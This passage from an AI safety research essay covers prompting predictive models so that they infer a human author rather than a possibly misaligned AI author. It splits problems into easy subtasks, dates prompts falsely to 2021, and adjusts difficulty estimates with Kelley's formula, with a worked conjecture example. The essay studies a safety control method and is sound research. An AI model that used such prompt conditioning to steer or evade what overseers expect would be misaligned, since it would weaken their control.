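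The chance that people solve the whole problem is the chance that they find the split, times the chance that they complete all the pieces, times the chance that they join them. If people find the split one time in 10,000, complete each of ten pieces 90% of the time, and always join them, they solve the problem about once in 29,000 attempts, which the ratings of the pieces don't show.

A split that is hard to find is a problem for author inference only if it appears in the prompt. If a person found the split and each prompt contains one self-contained piece, the pieces may be as ordinary as they look. When a prompt sets out the whole plan, author inference also has to account for who came up with it.

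Users have reason to be suspicious when every piece of a famous unsolved problem is rated easy. If specialists have tried hard to solve the problem, either this way of splitting it was very hard to find, or at least one rating is wrong, or solving all the pieces wouldn't solve the problem.

Meyerson and colleagues included a working strategy for the puzzle in every prompt, so the million easy steps tested how well the model could follow a plan, which they call execution, but not whether it could find one, which they call insight. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can feasibly split into steps this small.

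Splitting a task into subtasks usually takes expert work. In *How Far Are We?* (2026), a study of mathematical modelling contests, a language model proposed the subtasks, and experts checked them against the original problem and had them revised until nothing important was missing. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) warns that models may skip necessary subtasks or add irrelevant ones. *An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) tries to replace such guesswork by writing a task as a set of constraints and choosing the split with a formal measure of complexity, but many research problems would be hard to write in that form.

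Hubinger and colleagues suggest that users could ask the predictor for promising ways to split the problem. That request also needs its own rating, which may well be the highest in the project. They also point out that the best split for an AI may differ from the best one for people. Asking for a split that suits an AI's strengths reveals to the predictor that AIs are involved.

Joining the pieces has its own difficulties. If each of 20 lemmas has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are is 36%. Separately written pieces may also use different definitions or rely on incompatible assumptions. And if a predictor is used to join them, its prompt has to contain all of them, which makes this the most extreme case of feeding answers back into the predictor. It is safer for people to join the pieces.

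### Why the same estimate can mean different things

Users request the subtasks with low difficulty estimates, and some of those estimates are low only by mistake. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose the option with the best estimate will be disappointed on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. Taking the lowest of several ratings has the same effect. If three experts rate the same subtask with independent errors, the lowest rating will on average be 0.85 standard deviations too low.

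To work out the size of the effect, it helps to put difficulty on a scale:

difficulty = log₁₀(failed attempts ÷ successful attempts)

People succeed in half of their attempts at a subtask of difficulty 0, one in 11 at difficulty 1, and one in 101 at difficulty 2. In this example, we set the human limit at 1 and assume that both the true difficulties in a pool of subtasks and the errors in the estimates follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

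A standard correction for test scores, known as Kelley's formula, moves each estimate towards the average of its pool. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, writes it in the form

adjusted estimate = (1 − *r*) × pool average + *r* × estimate

where *r* is the reliability, the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences. Here real differences and errors contribute equally, so *r* is 0.5, and the adjusted estimate is halfway between the original one and the pool average. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.71.

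When a subtask's estimated difficulty is 0.5, the chance that its true difficulty exceeds the limit of 1 depends on the pool's average. If the pool averages 0, the adjusted estimate is 0.25 and the chance is 14%. If the pool averages 2, the adjusted estimate is 1.25 and the chance is 64%. The table also shows how low an estimate has to be to bring that chance down to 5%.

| Pool average | Chance that a subtask with an estimate of 0.5 exceeds the limit | Highest estimate with a 5% chance or less | Share of the pool that passes | Share truly within the limit |
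| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 14% | −0.33 | 41% | 84% |
| 1 | 36% | −1.33 | 5% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | −2.33 | 0.1% | 16% |

Subtasks of very hard problems therefore need much wider margins. In the last row, a subtask passes only if it looks like something people do successfully 99.5% of the time. About one in 900 passes, although one in six is within human reach, so the user needs better estimates as well as a wider margin. Averaging two estimates with independent errors raises the share that passes from 0.1% to only 0.8%.

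The choice of pool strongly affects the adjusted estimate, and no single choice is uniquely correct. Brennan points out that a test-taker has an adjusted score for each group they belong to. Similarly, the same lemma could count as a typical lemma in graph theory or as a piece of a problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades. A user who chooses the pool after seeing the estimate can make almost any subtask pass. The adjustment also treats an unusually easy piece of a hard problem as harder than it is, which causes false alarms.

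### A stepwise procedure

The evidence supports roughly the following order of work.

1. Fix the supposed author, the date and the standard of quality. These determine who belongs in the human reference group, how many of the attempts come from AI, and how good AI is at the task.
2. Decide what chance of an AI author is acceptable. If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, a request is worth making only when that chance is below 1%. The odds formula turns this into the lowest acceptable human success rate, which is the human limit.
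3. Choose the pool and estimate its average before anyone rates the subtask. If two pools seem equally suitable, use the harder one.
4. Obtain at least two estimates that tend to go wrong in different ways, from people who don't know each other's answers.
5. Combine the estimates with the pool average, and accept the subtask only if it is very unlikely to exceed the limit. The costlier a miss, the wider the margin.
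6. Send each accepted subtask in a fresh prompt, starting with a modest version. Raise the requested quality in small steps, and stop when the answers no longer improve or the next step would exceed the limit.
7. Have people check and join the answers.

The sixth step combines "ask for less" with the list of increasingly unlikely requests that Hubinger and colleagues suggest. Each version on the list needs to be cleared separately.

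### One problem, worked through

Suppose a user wants to prove a conjecture from 2010 about how many colours a certain family of networks needs so that no two linked points match. Several specialists have tried and failed. The user finds a possible split into four subtasks and dates every prompt to 2021, when AI could not have done this work. An AI author is then possible only if the date is false. The numbers that follow are invented.

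The user assumes that the predictor attributes 0.1% of the attempts to a recent AI author with a false date, and that this AI would succeed 90% of the time. The chance of an AI author then stays below 1% only if people succeed in at least 9% of their attempts, or about one in 11. The human limit is therefore 1 on the difficulty scale.

Experts guess what share of specialists would succeed at each subtask, and a small baseline measures success on similar tasks. The user converts both figures to the difficulty scale. If each has an error with a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent, the adjusted difficulty is the average of three numbers, the two estimates and the pool average. The user rejects any subtask whose difficulty has more than a 5% chance of exceeding the limit.

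| Subtask | Pool average | Experts' guess | Baseline on similar tasks | Adjusted difficulty | Chance of exceeding the limit | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of partial results up to 2021 | −1 | 90% | 90% | −0.97 | under 0.1% | Accept |
| Program that tests the conjecture on small networks | −1 | 80% | 70% | −0.66 | 0.2% | Accept |
| Proof for networks without short loops, by a known method | 0 | 60% | 40% | 0 | 4% | Accept |
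| Lemma that extends the proof to all networks | 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 28% | Reject |

The last two subtasks have identical estimates, but the user accepts the proof because it comes from a pool of ordinary lemmas and rejects the lemma because it is the piece the specialists probably got stuck on. The rejected lemma's baseline may also be too optimistic, since it used similar lemmas that somebody had already proved.

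The date is another reason to reject the lemma. The lemma and the proof for the special case would together have settled the conjecture in 2021, but the predictor's training data shows that nobody did. If the date were current and AI made 10% of the attempts, the chance of an AI author at the lemma's adjusted difficulty would be about 36%.

Even the survey would have about a 10% chance of an AI author if it had the same current date, so in this example the old date does more than the choice of easy subtasks to make a human author likely.

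For the proof, the user writes three prompts. The first presents it as part of a student's thesis, the second as part of a paper in a specialist journal, and the third as part of a paper in a leading journal. Suppose the third version also passes the difficulty check. Readers who don't know which prompt produced which answer find that 60%, 85% and 85% of the steps are correct. The user keeps the second version, because the third sets a higher standard but doesn't increase the share of correct steps.

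These tests also add risk. Trying three versions of each accepted subtask five times takes 45 requests. A 0.2% chance of an AI author per request is about right for the proof at its adjusted difficulty. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one AI author across the 45 requests is then 9%, and at the 1% limit it would be 36%. Fewer trials would reduce the risk but make it harder to tell whether the answers are still improving.

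The user ends up with a survey, a program and a proof of a special case, but not a proof of the conjecture. The user could give the lemma to a human specialist or try to split it further. Rewording it until an expert gives it a lower rating would only bring back the selection effect.

### Costs and untested steps

Ten baseline attempts at each of the four subtasks would cost $8,000 at the $200 per task that *ABC-Bench* paid its biologists. The experts who split the problem, rate the subtasks and check the answers would cost more, and they may be among the few people who could have done the subtasks themselves. The larger drawback is that the procedure tends to reject the subtasks that matter most, so the user can't request that work.

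The statistics are standard, but nobody has measured the inputs they need for research subtasks, namely the size of the errors in difficulty estimates and the correlation between two proxies' errors. If experts and baselines miss the same hidden difficulty, the second estimate adds little.

The procedure also assumes that predictors are more likely to infer a human author when subtasks are easier, and that they treat an old date on a new prompt as genuine. Both assumptions are largely untested. Researchers could more easily test whether risks accumulate over requests by giving a model 200 prompts and recording the probability it assigns to an AI author for each one. Values near 1% on every prompt would mean that the model's predictions are uncertain and the risk accumulates, while values close to 0 or 100% would mean that most of the uncertainty is the user's.

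Researchers could test the rest by rehearsing the whole procedure on a problem that people solved after the model's training data ended. They would split the problem without looking at the solution, then compare the ratings with the solution's published history to see whether the user had rejected the pieces that people found hard.
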